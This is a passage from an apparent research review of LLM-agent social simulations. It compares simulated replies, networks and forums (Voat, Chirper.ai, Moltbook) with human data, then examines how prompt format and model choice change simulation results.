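- Having a model write 20 replies, and keeping the one that a second program rated most human, usually lowered accuracy by a further 5 to 10 points.

Even the best combinations left the classifier right about 70% to 80% of the time.

At first, hashtags and emojis made many of the simulated replies on X easy to identify. Better prompts largely fixed this, and average word length became the most useful clue on all three platforms. Toxicity and emotional language remained good clues. The wrong emotional tone is a bigger problem than slightly long words, especially if the researcher wants to study hostility or if the agents react to tone.

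The replies that were hardest to detect were also slightly further in meaning from what the real user had written. Pagan and colleagues' figures suggest little relation between sounding human and saying what a person would say, although the researchers see a trade-off between the two. The most human-sounding of the 20 candidate replies was also the closest in meaning about 5% to 10% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. A simulation can't select replies for meaning in any case, because it would need the real reply to compare them with.

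Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) found similar results with a newer model, Qwen3 8B, on English and German tweets. In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, they trained a classifier to tell whether a reply came from a person, a prompted model or a fine-tuned model. With the best combination of clues, it identified prompted replies with an F1 of about 0.8 in both languages. For fine-tuned replies, the score was 0.69 in German and 0.64 in English, compared with roughly 0.33 for guessing. Prompted replies expressed positive emotions more often than human replies and used more complex sentences, with more conjunctions.

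Fine-tuning therefore narrows the gap in style but does not close it. Using a larger model has not closed it either, although the evidence is thin. The only large model in the test by Pagan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B, was no harder to detect than the small ones, but it dates from 2024. Both 2026 experiments used models with 8 billion parameters, so none of this work covers the far more capable models of late 2026. Greater capability alone may not solve the problem, because Pagan and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions were easier to detect than versions without that training. Training a model to be helpful may also make it worse at imitating people who are annoyed.

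### A simulated forum and the real one

The tests so far cover one reply at a time. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) compares a whole simulated community with the real one it was modelled on, the technology forum on Voat. Voat was a Reddit-like site with a largely right-wing user base that closed in 2020. The researchers ran the simulation 30 times, for 30 simulated days each, and compared the results with 30 separate 30-day periods on the real forum.

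The simulation used Dolphin Mistral 24B, a model without the usual safety training, because ordinary chatbots tend to avoid arguments. Each persona had an age, an education level, one of four right-of-centre political outlooks, a few interests and an instruction about how toxic to be. Agents could share links that people had posted on the real forum. The agents had no memory of their own, but when one opened a thread, its prompt included up to three earlier messages from that thread.

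| Average for 30 days | Simulation | Voat |
|---|---|---|
| Opening posts | 593 | 569 |
| Users | 610 | 591 |
| Comments | 904 | 733 |
| Toxicity of all messages (0 to 1) | 0.143 | 0.119 |
| Toxicity of opening posts (0 to 1) | 0.116 | 0.031 |
| Average clustering score | 0.017 | 0.004 |
| Pairs of users with repeated exchanges | 5.9% | 8.7% |
| Share of ties held by the top 1% of users (median) | 7.2% | 20.3% |

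The numbers of posts and users match Voat's well, but this is weak evidence about the agents because Tomašević and colleagues used Voat data to set the population's growth and the chances of posting. Almost every topic in the simulation had a counterpart on Voat, but this too is weak evidence, because the agents share Voat's links and have interests chosen to suit the forum.

The simulation did worse on features that the researchers had not set so directly. Its opening posts were about 3.8 times as toxic as real ones, while its comments were about 0.85 times as toxic. People on Voat usually opened a discussion politely and became unpleasant in the comments, so the agents put toxicity in the wrong places, as did the agents in the Italian election study. The two errors partly cancelled out, leaving average toxicity only about 20% too high overall. Much of the toxicity came from the personas.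 When the researchers replaced them with neutral ones in a separate set of shorter runs, average toxicity fell by 47%.

The simulated network also lacked Voat's small group of dominant users. On Voat, about 5% of the users in the largest connected group formed a dense core, compared with about 20% in the simulation. Tomašević and colleagues suggest that the agents' lack of memory and a limit on how much each could do at once kept them from becoming dominant or returning to the same opponents. This is plausible, since an agent can't resume an argument it has no record of, but they did not test it by running a version with memory.

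### Choosing ties by party

Language models can choose realistic numbers of friends but too often choose people who share their politics. In *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024) had models choose friends among 50 personas without generating any posts. The personas resembled the US population, and each consisted of a gender, age, race or ethnicity, religion and political affiliation. The researchers generated 30 networks with each of three methods and compared them with eight real friendship networks, including ones of physicians, students and prisoners.

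When asked to generate a whole social network at once, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced unrealistically few ties and too little clustering. The networks were much more realistic when the model played one persona at a time and picked that persona's friends from a list. If the list also showed existing friendships, a few personas became very popular, as happens in real networks. Across several structural measures, these networks resembled real ones more closely than standard mathematical models did, even when those models were fitted to the real data.

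Politics influenced the choice of friends far too much. Cross-party friendships were 82% rarer than chance would predict when the model was given only the personas, and 66% rarer when it was also given existing friendships. An earlier study of Twitter by Halberstam and Knight found that cross-party ties were 47% rarer than chance would predict. If the two parties were equally large, about 9% or 17% of simulated ties would cross party lines, compared with about 26% of real ones. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, two of the most capable models in the test, produced no cross-party friendships at all, and their networks split into two separate parts.

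Chang and colleagues tested whether the political split was due to other traits that correlate with party. They shuffled the personas' characteristics so that party no longer correlated with race or religion, and the political split remained by far the strongest. The models also gave a short reason for each choice, mentioning politics 87% of the time and religion, the next most common, 43% of the time, though such explanations are weak evidence of why a model made a choice.

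A persona with only five facts makes party unusually prominent, and people on a real platform rarely see each other described this way. Adding interests might have made party less prominent, but the model wrote the interests too, and its choices followed political stereotypes. "Social justice" appeared among the interests of 62.5% of Democrats and 0.2% of Republicans. Even when the model was given only interests, politics divided the network more than any other characteristic.

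The comparison with Twitter is imperfect because Twitter follows are not friendships. The eight friendship networks had no data on politics, so the researchers had to take their political benchmarks from other studies. But those studies also covered family, trusted contacts and people who discuss politics together, and all these groups were less divided than the simulated friends. Halberstam and Knight sampled people who follow politicians, which probably made Twitter look more divided than it was.

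This bias could explain part of the split on Larooij and Törnberg's platform, where only about 8% of follows crossed party lines. The agents there chose accounts after reading posts, so the two tasks differ. But a researcher who sees such a split should first test how the same model chooses friends from a bare list.

### Too little variety

A simulation can get the average person right and still lack unusual people. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, call the result an "average persona". They trace it to training, which rewards a language model for predicting the most likely words and so favours common views over rare ones. In one of their examples, players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. GPT-4 often chose 33, 50 and 66, as people do, but chose other numbers much less often than people do.

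The latest version of their paper, from July 2026, reviews 21 prominent simulation studies. Fourteen compared their agents with human data, and all of these checked averages. Only nine of the 21 also checked how much the agents varied. Seven of those found less variation than among people, and the other two did not show that their agents varied as much as people do. The review covers leading conferences and highly cited papers, which may differ from the rest of the field.

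*LLMs are Introvert* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) compared 200 agents with 200 human volunteers. Both groups read stories about awkward situations, such as finding out that a close friend had given a party and invited everyone else, and rated reactions such as anger and desire for revenge on a five-point scale. On several questions, people used the whole scale while the agents stayed within a narrow range. The agents' answers to different questions were also too closely correlated. Agents that said they would threaten the other person nearly always said they would hurt them too (a correlation of 0.86), while the correlations between people's answers were mostly much weaker.

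The same researchers simulated three real Reddit discussions and found that the agents' opinions became less varied than the real users' as the simulation went on. To improve the agents, Zhang and colleagues gave them a memory for emotional experiences and had them reason through a social situation in stages. Individual agents became more accurate, but the spread of opinions across the population hardly became more realistic. The F1 score for taking the same stance as the real user rose from 0.626 to 0.745, while the error in the spread of opinions fell only from 0.087 to 0.082. The improved simulation also ran for more steps, so the two error figures are not strictly comparable.

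Whether variation among agents matters depends on the question. In Schelling's model of segregation, separate neighbourhoods form even if all agents follow the same rule. In other models, the outcome depends on how agents differ. Wu and colleagues mention the threshold models of the sociologist Mark Granovetter, in which people act once enough others have done so. Suppose 100 users could repost a rumour, and one would do so unprompted, another after one repost, another after two, and so on up to 99. Each repost then triggers the next until all 100 users have reposted the rumour. If every user instead waits for 50 others, the average threshold is almost the same, but nobody reposts the rumour.

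Chang and colleagues also report that their simulated networks varied less than the real ones. This finding is weaker evidence, because all the simulated networks connected the same 50 personas, while the real ones came from communities as different as a prison and a group of doctors.

### When errors become input

A simple calculation shows how far agents that are slightly too polite could push each other's tone. Suppose tone runs from 0 (hostile) to 1 (friendly), and every agent is 0.05 friendlier than the person it represents. Suppose also that agents adopt a fraction *c* of any change in the average tone of their feed. The first posts are 0.05 too friendly. The agents who read them add their own 0.05 to the *c* × 0.05 they have picked up, and their readers do the same. The total error approaches:

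- long-run error = 0.05 / (1 − *c*)

With *c* at 0.5 the error doubles to 0.10, and with *c* at 0.8 it grows to 0.25.

Random errors are less of a problem, because they partly cancel out. If each of the ten posts in a feed has an unrelated error of about 0.2, the error in their average is only about 0.06, and a longer feed would reduce it further. A bias shared by all agents stays the same however many posts a reader sees. The agents in a simulation usually run on one model, so they are likely to share its biases. Errors in ties also affect what agents read. If follows crossed party lines as often as in the Twitter figures above, two or three of every ten posts from followed accounts would come from the other party. With the ties that GPT-4o chose, none would.

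This calculation shows what could happen. The individual errors are well documented, and there is evidence that agents respond to what they read. In the experiment on remote work, a rude sentence made a post less persuasive. In the Voat simulation, an agent's wording was most similar to the message just before it, and the similarity faded over about three turns, which matches the number of earlier messages in the prompt. But none of these studies measured *c*, or showed that feedback between agents made a group-level result less accurate. Zhang and colleagues state that individual errors spread through the whole network, but they did not test this. The falling variety of opinions in their simulation would fit such a process, but it would equally fit the fixed pull that Probine and colleagues measured, which moves each agent towards the same opinion whatever the others write.

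The Voat results also count against the simplest version of the argument. The simulated opening posts were much more toxic than real ones, but the comments below them were less toxic than real comments, and toxicity did not increase as threads got longer. Agents with a memory might behave differently.

Researchers could measure the effect of the loop by simulating the same real conversation twice. In one version, each agent would read only what the real users had written up to that point, so errors in earlier simulated posts could not affect it. In the other, the agents would read each other's posts. If the second version ended up further from the real conversation, the extra distance would be the error the loop added.

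## What happens on platforms populated only by agents

Two public platforms have run this kind of loop on a much larger scale than any simulation described so far. Chirper.ai, which resembles X, opened in April 2023, and Moltbook, which resembles Reddit, opened in January 2026. On both, coupled generation among tens of thousands of language-model agents has gone on for weeks or months.

### Agents with nobody to imitate

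Neither Chirper.ai nor Moltbook simulates a human population, so differences between their agents and people aren't failures of simulation. On Chirper.ai, a person writes a short description of an agent, and the platform's language model expands it into a backstory. According to *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023), predefined prompt rules then govern what the agent posts, likes and follows. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, found that popular subjects for backstories included AI, anime and cats. Moltbook's agents mostly present themselves as software. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, report that 62% of profiles there refer to AI or technology and 18% describe a helper or assistant.

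The platforms' instructions also start much of the activity. Moltbook's agents typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent working on its owner's computer. The owner installs a Moltbook file that instructs the agent to fetch a checklist from the site at regular intervals and carry it out. The agent looks at the feed, may comment or post, and stops until the next round. People can intervene too. Chirper.ai lets an agent's creator direct it to comment on a particular post. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) warns that early Moltbook had little or no way to check whether an agent or a person operated an account.

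Platforms populated only by agents can show whether posts and ties affect each other in the usual way when a network's overall structure looks normal, but they can't show how closely agents resemble people.

### Chirper.ai and Mastodon

Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network*, compared 65,856 Chirper.ai agents with users of mastodon.social, the largest server of the human network Mastodon. They collected 7.7 million posts and comments from the agents and 16.1 million posts from Mastodon. The rows on abuse exclude Mastodon accounts labelled as bots.

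| Measure | Chirper.ai | Mastodon |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with an emoji | 23.2% | 3.3% |
| Posts that mention another account | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Toxic posts | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| Harassing posts | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Violent posts | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Average clustering score | 0.095 | 0.149 |
| Users in the largest connected group | 76% | 26% |

The agents were less abusive than people in these three categories, and also used fewer insults and less profanity. On average, 16.7% of the comments on an abusive post were abusive, compared with 2.0% on other posts. Abusive comments were also closer in meaning to the post when the post was abusive. This suggests that agents responded to what they read, although creators may have contributed to this pattern by sending their agents to particular posts. Still, 83% of abusive comments appeared under posts that were not abusive.

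Mentions, which are supposed to connect two users, show more clearly that agents' text can imply ties that don't exist. Zhu and colleagues looked up 232,858 mentions of accounts that were missing from their dataset and found that 99.83% of these accounts did not exist. Their summary overstates the problem by applying this percentage to all mentions, including those of accounts already in the dataset. Sometimes an agent had invented a long string of characters, and sometimes it had left out the space after a real name, so that the name ran into the next word. Neither kind of mention reached anyone, but a researcher who only counted posts with mentions would conclude that these agents were unusually sociable.

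In the largest connected group, every user can reach every other through a chain of follows. Some of the large gap in that row may come from how the researchers found users. They found many of the agents through the links of agents they already had, which favours well-connected ones, but took the Mastodon users from a public timeline.

### A year of follows

Hashemi and Macy studied 32,000 English-language agents on Chirper.ai between April 2023 and May 2024. Posts by agents in the same cluster of the follow network were 1.22 times as similar in meaning as posts by agents from different clusters. Since agents might have become similar after following each other, the researchers also looked at each follow at the moment it happened. Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow a similar agent, so at least some of the similarity existed before the follow could have influenced them.

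The evidence for influence is weaker. Similarity between connected agents rose about sixfold over a year, while their posts moved away from their backstories. The rise also appeared among the 4,805 agents that had no backstory. Hashemi and Macy consider this consistent with social influence but say that their study can't establish causes. The agents could also have been drifting towards the same default style, much like the pull towards a fixed opinion that Probine and colleagues measured. Unconnected agents would then have become more similar too, but the main analysis doesn't report their similarity over the same period. The posts also became easier for detection software to identify as machine-written, which would fit a shared drift. The platform ran its agents on a pool of language models, according to *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), so changes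 to that pool are another possible cause.

Neighbours appear to have at most a modest influence on an agent's politics. Hashemi and Macy trained a program to predict whether an agent leaned liberal or conservative. It reached an F1 score of 0.64 using only the agent's backstory, and 0.69 when it also used the posts and opinions of the agent's neighbours. Homophily, the tendency to form ties with similar agents, could produce this gain even if neighbours had no influence.

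Two measures of political division give opposite comparisons between agents and people. Among 1,988 agents with a clear political leaning, follows across party lines were 66% rarer than chance would predict, compared with 47% in the Twitter study by Halberstam and Knight, so the agents were more divided by that measure. But their assortativity was only 0.13, compared with 0.58 for people, which makes them much less divided. The measures could differ this way if liberal agents had far more ties than conservative ones, because the first calculates chance from each side's share of agents and assortativity calculates it from each side's share of tie ends. Liberals made up 84% of these agents. If they held about 94.5% of the tie ends, chance alone would put only about 10% of follows across party lines, close to the actual share of about 9%. Most of the apparent division would then come from liberal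 agents having more ties rather than from a preference for one's own side.

The follow network looked fairly ordinary overall. About 43% of follows were mutual, similar to human networks. The average path length was 3.0, but paths were just as short in a random network where every agent kept the same number of ties, so short paths can arise without social behaviour. More agents than expected had 10 to 25 ties. Researchers who have seen such a spike on human platforms have attributed it to bots.

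### Moltbook's familiar totals

Moltbook looked like a human network within days. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) analysed its first three and a half days, with 6,159 active agents and 115,031 comments. Activity was heavy-tailed, with a few agents producing a very large share of it (Gini coefficient 0.84). The average path length was 2.91, slightly shorter than Facebook's in the early 2010s. In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, Hou and Ji (2026) collected data two days later and found 17,417 agents with 161,320 links between them, close to the number expected in a human network of the same size.

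The conversations were much less like those between people. In Holtz's data, 93.5% of comments received no reply, and when one agent replied to another, the other replied back only about 20% of the time. More than a third of messages were exact copies of other messages, and seven templates, including some cryptocurrency advertisements, made up 16% of the total.

Zerhoudi and colleagues covered the first 40 days, with 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from about 120,000 agents. Their main findings are:

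- Only 3.3% of links between agents were mutual, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms.
- In 85.6% of threads with comments, no comment ever received a reply.
- In 91.4% of those threads, the author of the post never commented.
- A classifier found no argumentative connection between 64.6% of comments and the messages they answered.
- 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their profile.

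The size of the reciprocity gap depends on what researchers count. The 22% refers to mutual follows on Twitter, so only the 30% to 60% range for people's interactions is a fair comparison. All three estimates for Moltbook are below that range, from Holtz's 20% down to about 1% in the study by Price and colleagues. That study had data only on comments made directly on posts, so if Ana comments on Ben's post and Ben replies to her comment, it counts as a one-way tie.

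The share of flat threads is probably somewhat too high, because the program that collected the data missed some replies to comments, and Zerhoudi and colleagues went back for complete threads on only 7,243 of the busiest posts. But Holtz's figure, from a separate collection, indicates just as little back-and-forth.

The 64.6% is harder to interpret because the classifier was trained on human debates and nobody ran it on comparable human threads. Replies such as "Congratulations!" and "Where did you read that?" can be sensible without arguing for or against anything. Shared vocabulary gives a rough check. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that a comment and its post had 3.2% of their words in common (elsewhere they give 0.7%), while Holtz found 4.1% for randomly paired messages. The samples and methods differ, but these figures show no sign that comments used the words of the posts above them.

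The 97.9% figure for the profiles depends heavily on where agents post by default, because 63% of all posts went to one community, "general", which few agents would have as a special interest.

The totals for Moltbook mix language-model agents with simple scripts, and the scripts make the conversations look worse. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute 64% of the posts in "general" to automated commands for creating cryptocurrency tokens. The busiest agent still active at the end had performed 58,995 actions, typically 0.012 seconds apart, which is too fast for a language model to read a post and write a reply.

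### Why two separate checks can both pass

Suppose a researcher randomly shuffles the text of all the comments on a platform but keeps the record of who commented on whom. An objection to higher bus fares might now appear under a post about cats. The ties are unchanged, so every network measure stays the same, including the Gini coefficient, path length, modularity and reciprocity. Every measure of the text as a whole, including average length, toxicity and vocabulary, also stays the same, since the shuffle only moves comments around. If the researcher compared the network and the text with Reddit's separately, the scrambled platform would match Reddit exactly as well as the original did.

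Moltbook failed some checks that use ties alone, such as reciprocity and thread depth. On a platform with longer exchanges, agents might pass these checks while ignoring what the others had written. Detecting this requires a measure that considers each text together with its tie, such as whether a comment is closer in meaning to the post it replies to than to another post from the same community and day. Simulations that generate texts and ties separately need the same kind of test.

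Chirper.ai passes one such test because its agents tended to follow others whose posts resembled their own. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) applied two further tests to Moltbook, and both results were close to zero.

They first tested whether agents learn from votes. They split each agent's posts into blocks of, for example, ten, and picked out the 30% with the highest scores and the 30% with the lowest. They then measured whether the next block moved towards the high-scoring posts and away from the low-scoring ones. On average it did neither, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the scores. However, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that more than half of posts on Moltbook had no upvotes, so agents often had nothing to learn from.

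In the other test, Li and colleagues checked whether commenting on a post made an agent's later posts more similar to it. They compared the post with the agent's own posts from before and after the comment (20 of each, for example). The later posts were no more similar to it than the earlier ones. The result was the same when they used a random post from the same day instead. They call this "interaction without influence".

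This seems to conflict with the growing similarity on Chirper.ai, but the studies measured different things. One comment on a stranger's post is a much weaker exposure than a year of following someone. Memory might also matter, but researchers disagree about which agents have it. Li and colleagues write that Moltbook's agents have a memory and Chirper.ai's don't. Zerhoudi and colleagues write that Moltbook's agents keep nothing between sessions, and Hashemi and Macy describe how Chirper.ai's agents store their past posts and actions. If the last two papers are right, only Chirper.ai's agents could build on earlier exchanges.

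Agents on Moltbook could influence one another, but most had little time to do so, and many stopped acting before anyone could have influenced them. Price and colleagues found a median of 2.48 minutes between an account's first and last recorded action.

### When the instructions changed

Zerhoudi and colleagues wanted to know how much the instructions explain these patterns. They found 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and identified six changes in them. They compared the week before each change with the week after, except for the last change, for which they had only four days of later data.

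| Date in 2026 | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit on the number of comments | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Agents run the checklist every 30 minutes instead of every 4 hours | Posts with any comment fell from 90% to 32% |
| 8 February | Limits on new agents' first day | First-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0 per agent |
| 14 February | Ban on promoting cryptocurrency in "general" | Cryptocurrency posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
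| 25 February | Puzzle to solve before a post becomes visible, and looser advice on following | Posts rose by 160%, and spam from 8% to 16% |
| About 1 March | New checklist | Posts fell by 48% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits take effect immediately, while agents ignore general advice until it becomes a step in the checklist. They note that early instructions mentioned upvoting but did not make it a step, and that agents rarely upvoted comments. The community named "general" was prominent for a similar reason, since every example of how to post named it.

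The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the table suggests. The limits of 8 February allowed a new agent 20 comments on its first day, but new agents' average fell from about 29 comments to 0.4. They also averaged 3.6 posts, although the limit was three. Within days, the platform filled with bulk posts, which reached almost 149,000 in a day while comments fell below 10,000. Many of the new accounts may have been scripts that never commented. The effect of the cryptocurrency ban is also smaller than it looks. Cryptocurrency's share of posts in "general" fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, which means that all posting there fell by about 80% in the same period.

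The checklist introduced in March complicates the distinction between limits and advice. It advised agents not to post just because time had passed, and posting then fell by almost half. It also made replying to activity on one's own posts the top priority, but this had no visible effect in four days. Authors took part in 13.1% of threads before the change and 12.7% after. The checklist may not have caused the fall in posting, since posts had more than doubled the week before and could have been returning to their earlier level.

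Some features, such as the similar self-descriptions and the agreeable tone, persisted through all six changes, and Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute them to the language models. This is plausible for tone, because training teaches chatbots to be agreeable. But none of the six changes tried to alter how agents describe themselves, so it's unsurprising that the descriptions stayed similar. The researchers also give two different explanations for agents' absence from threads they had started, attributing it to the old checklist in one place and to the models in another.

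The instructions probably explain much of how often and where agents post. It is unclear whether they also explain why agents don't respond to each other, because the only change aimed at that came too late in the study. A researcher could test this on a private copy of the platform by running the same model with several checklists, then several models with the same checklist. Hou and Ji point out that people design and configure the agents, so network patterns in any such data may reflect those people's choices.

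### The view that communities do form

Other researchers interpret the same platforms more favourably. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, Lin and colleagues found that the more than 150,000 Moltbook agents they studied organised themselves into communities with recognisable themes, from travel and finance to consciousness. They conclude that lasting populations of agents develop reproducible social structures without human guidance. Manik and Wang examined 39,026 posts and found few toxic responses, even to posts that urged others to act, which they interpret as a sign that the agents regulate themselves. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe clustered neighbourhoods around prominent hubs. They accept that sustained exchanges between pairs of agents were rare, and suggest that technical coordination shapes this society more than conversation does.

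Lin and colleagues analyzed the descriptions that agents wrote for communities, but on Moltbook the posts often didn't match the description. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted the posts of 863 communities into 13 topics and found that 92.5% of the communities covered nearly all the topics in similar proportions. The travel community contained no posts about travel. Only 12 communities kept to a subject. These results are compatible with Lin and colleagues' findings, which are about what the communities are for.

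The claim about self-regulation depends on what counts as harm. Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled only 3.1% of messages as toxic, meaning insults or harassment, which agrees with Manik and Wang. They labelled another 17.3% as manipulative and 7.2% as malicious, a category that includes scams. Agents also rarely used downvotes, the most obvious tool for regulating each other. The ten authors who posted the most harmful messages received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

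Network measures better support the favourable view. Hou and Ji compared Moltbook with random networks in which each agent kept the same number of ties, and Moltbook had clearly higher modularity. Agents therefore interacted within groups more than their activity levels alone would predict. They could have chosen each other for what they wrote, or commented on each other because they saw the same part of the site.

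Price and colleagues found an even more divided network after they removed all communities with more than 100 members. The remaining 804 agents formed 99 groups, with a modularity of 0.90. But their network links any two agents that have posted in the same community, even if neither has read the other. Because 88% of agents posted in only one community, this rule makes each small community a tight group. If Ana, Ben and Carla each posted once in a chess community and never returned, they would form a perfect cluster even if they had never interacted.

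The homophily on Chirper.ai is stronger evidence that agents form groups, because the test for it compared what agents had written with whom they then followed. Moltbook's public data did not include a full list of who followed whom, so nobody has been able to repeat that test there.

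## Do group-level results survive changes of prompt, model and design?

A simulated network can match a real one and still depend on an arbitrary choice, such as whether the personas are written as paragraphs or lists. Suppose a researcher writes the personas in prose and gets a modularity of 0.40, while the real network has 0.41. If the same personas in bullet points would have given 0.25, the match is poor evidence about how people form groups, because the researcher may have happened to pick the format that fit.

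A result is robust if it survives reasonable changes of prompt, model or design, but it can still be wrong. For example, Chang and colleagues found a complete lack of cross-party friendships with GPT-4o, and the same unrealistic result appeared with Llama 3.1 70B.

Jinyi Ye and three colleagues at the University of Southern California tested robustness directly in two 2026 papers. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* came out in May, and *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* followed in October with more detailed results from the same two simulations. The team used GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, and ran each version 30 times.

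### One persona in three formats

The first simulation was a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Each game had ten rounds. Both agents had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. Ye's team wrote this persona as a short paragraph, a bullet list and a table.

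With GPT-5.2, agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when their persona was written as a paragraph and 23.0% when it was a bullet list. The table below gives the changes in cooperation reported in the October paper, in percentage points. Brackets mark differences that could easily be due to chance.

| Change of format | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
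| Paragraph to bullet list | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Paragraph to table | (−1.2) | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |

The May paper reports a 76-point drop for GPT-5.2, compared with 1 point for DeepSeek. However, the table lowered DeepSeek's cooperation by almost 8 points, so DeepSeek was somewhat less stable than the 1-point figure suggests.

The wording differs slightly across the three formats. The paragraph mentions "staying competitive" at the end of a sentence, while the bullet list has a separate line, "Stay strategic and competitive". The table has that line too, and GPT-5.2 still cooperated about 97% of the time when given the table, so the line alone can't explain GPT-5.2's drop with the bullet list. The bullet list and the table lowered Gemini's cooperation equally, so the wording may be the cause there.

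The team also changed the description of the game. Calling the two options "cooperate fairly" and "exploit" raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points and moved the other three models' by between −9 and +2 points. A 19.3-point increase means that GPT-5.2 cooperated at most 80.7% of the time under the standard description. Yet in the persona experiment, GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time in the same game with the same paragraph persona. The instructions differ slightly. For instance, the standard description tells agents that their goal is to maximise their total points, but the instructions in the persona experiment do not. Whatever the cause, the two seemingly identical baselines differ by at least 17 points, almost as much as the effect of the moral wording.

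How the prompt presented the earlier rounds mattered least. The team presented them as a table or in full sentences, each with and without summary statistics. The largest difference was 6 points for GPT-5.2 and less than 3 for Claude and DeepSeek. For Gemini it was 14 points, but its runs varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant.

### Playing against a program or against each other

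Errors in one agent's behaviour can grow when other agents respond to them, so Ye's team compared these games with games against four simple programs. One program always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random, and one copied the agent's previous move. Changing the persona from a paragraph to a bullet list shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against the programs and 75 when two agents played each other. The shift was also larger between agents for Claude (up from 32 to 78 points) and Gemini (from 7 to 36), but smaller for DeepSeek (down from 10 to 1).

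Changing the persona from a paragraph to a table had the opposite result for GPT-5.2, with an average effect of 59 points against the programs and only 1 point between agents. Against the program that always cooperated, agents with the table persona earned 2.00 more points per round than agents with the paragraph persona. This is the largest possible gap, since constant defection earns 5 points per round and constant cooperation earns 3. Agents with the table persona therefore defected against this program in every round, but they almost always cooperated with each other.

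Interaction could plausibly magnify the effect of a difference in format, because every defection gives the other player a reason to defect next time. However, the two kinds of game also used different prompts. One described the opponent as following a fixed policy, and the other described it as another model with the same kind of prompt. An agent may cooperate more readily with what it takes to be a copy of itself, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interaction.

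### Echo chambers on a fixed network

The second simulation is the echo-chamber experiment with 100 agents whose stances on AI regulation never change. A run lasts 15 rounds. By default, each agent has a 30% chance of being active in a round and sees up to five recent posts from its neighbours. Ye's team sorted the agents into opponents, neutrals and supporters of regulation. They measured the assortativity of replies and reposts, and the share that stayed within a group.

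In the May paper, the team first changed the network, with agents running on GPT-5.2. As they rewired it so that neighbours agreed more often, assortativity rose from 0.142 to 0.247 and then to 0.287, while the share of interactions within groups rose from 46% to 54% and then stayed there. The team treats 50% as the threshold for an echo chamber, so only the two more segregated networks had one. But with three groups, chance would put far fewer than half of the interactions within groups. For the least segregated network, the two measures together imply a chance level of about 37%, so even there agents interacted with their own group more than expected by chance.

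Next, the researchers changed who held the best-connected positions. Assortativity did not change significantly, but the share of interactions within groups was 69% when opponents of regulation held these positions and 76% when supporters did. Both figures are far above the 54% for the middle network in the first test, although the networks were about equally segregated. The paper does not explain this gap, which is larger than the effect of either change.

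The other changes are to settings that a reader of a published simulation might barely notice. The table shows their effects on assortativity, again with brackets around differences that could easily be due to chance. All the results columns except the first come from October.

| Change | GPT-5.2 (May) | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
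| Chance of being active, 30% to 50% | not significant | +0.068 | +0.103 | +0.108 | +0.107 |
| Memory, 2 to 4 rounds | not significant | (−0.009) | +0.063 | +0.080 | +0.092 |
| Feed, 5 to 10 posts | +0.030 | (+0.001) | (+0.010) | +0.015 | (+0.008) |
| Persona, bullet list to prose | not tested | −0.194 | (−0.002) | −0.035 | (−0.023) |

For GPT-5.2, feed length mattered and activity level did not in the May paper, but the reverse was true in the October paper. The October analysis compares runs that share a random seed, which makes small effects easier to detect and may be why activity became significant. Sharing seeds doesn't explain why the effect of a longer feed fell from 0.030 to 0.001, and the October paper does not discuss the change. In the October results, feed length hardly matters in any of the four models, and memory doesn't matter in GPT-5.2.

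For GPT-5.2, the format of the persona had a larger effect than the other three settings. Its agents chose the same type of action under both formats 99.7% of the time, but they replied to or reposted the same author only 55% of the time. With prose personas, GPT-5.2's agents turned to other groups 5 percentage points more often, while DeepSeek's did so 7 points less often. Some of the 45% of choices that differed is chance, but as with the disagreements between models over whom to follow, the amount is unknown because nobody measured how often an agent repeats its own choice when nothing changes.

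Besides the difference in layout, the bullet list gives the agent's stance as a number between −2 and 2, while the prose version uses words such as "strongly support". Gemma responded differently to numbers and arguments in the debate about the ship, so the number may matter more here than the bullet points.

### Instructions that describe the result

Changing a prompt's format is supposed to preserve its meaning. Researchers can also remove instructions that come close to describing the expected result, to test how much the result depends on them. *The PIMMUR Principles* flagged about half of prompts in its audit for this kind of steering, and includes two such tests.

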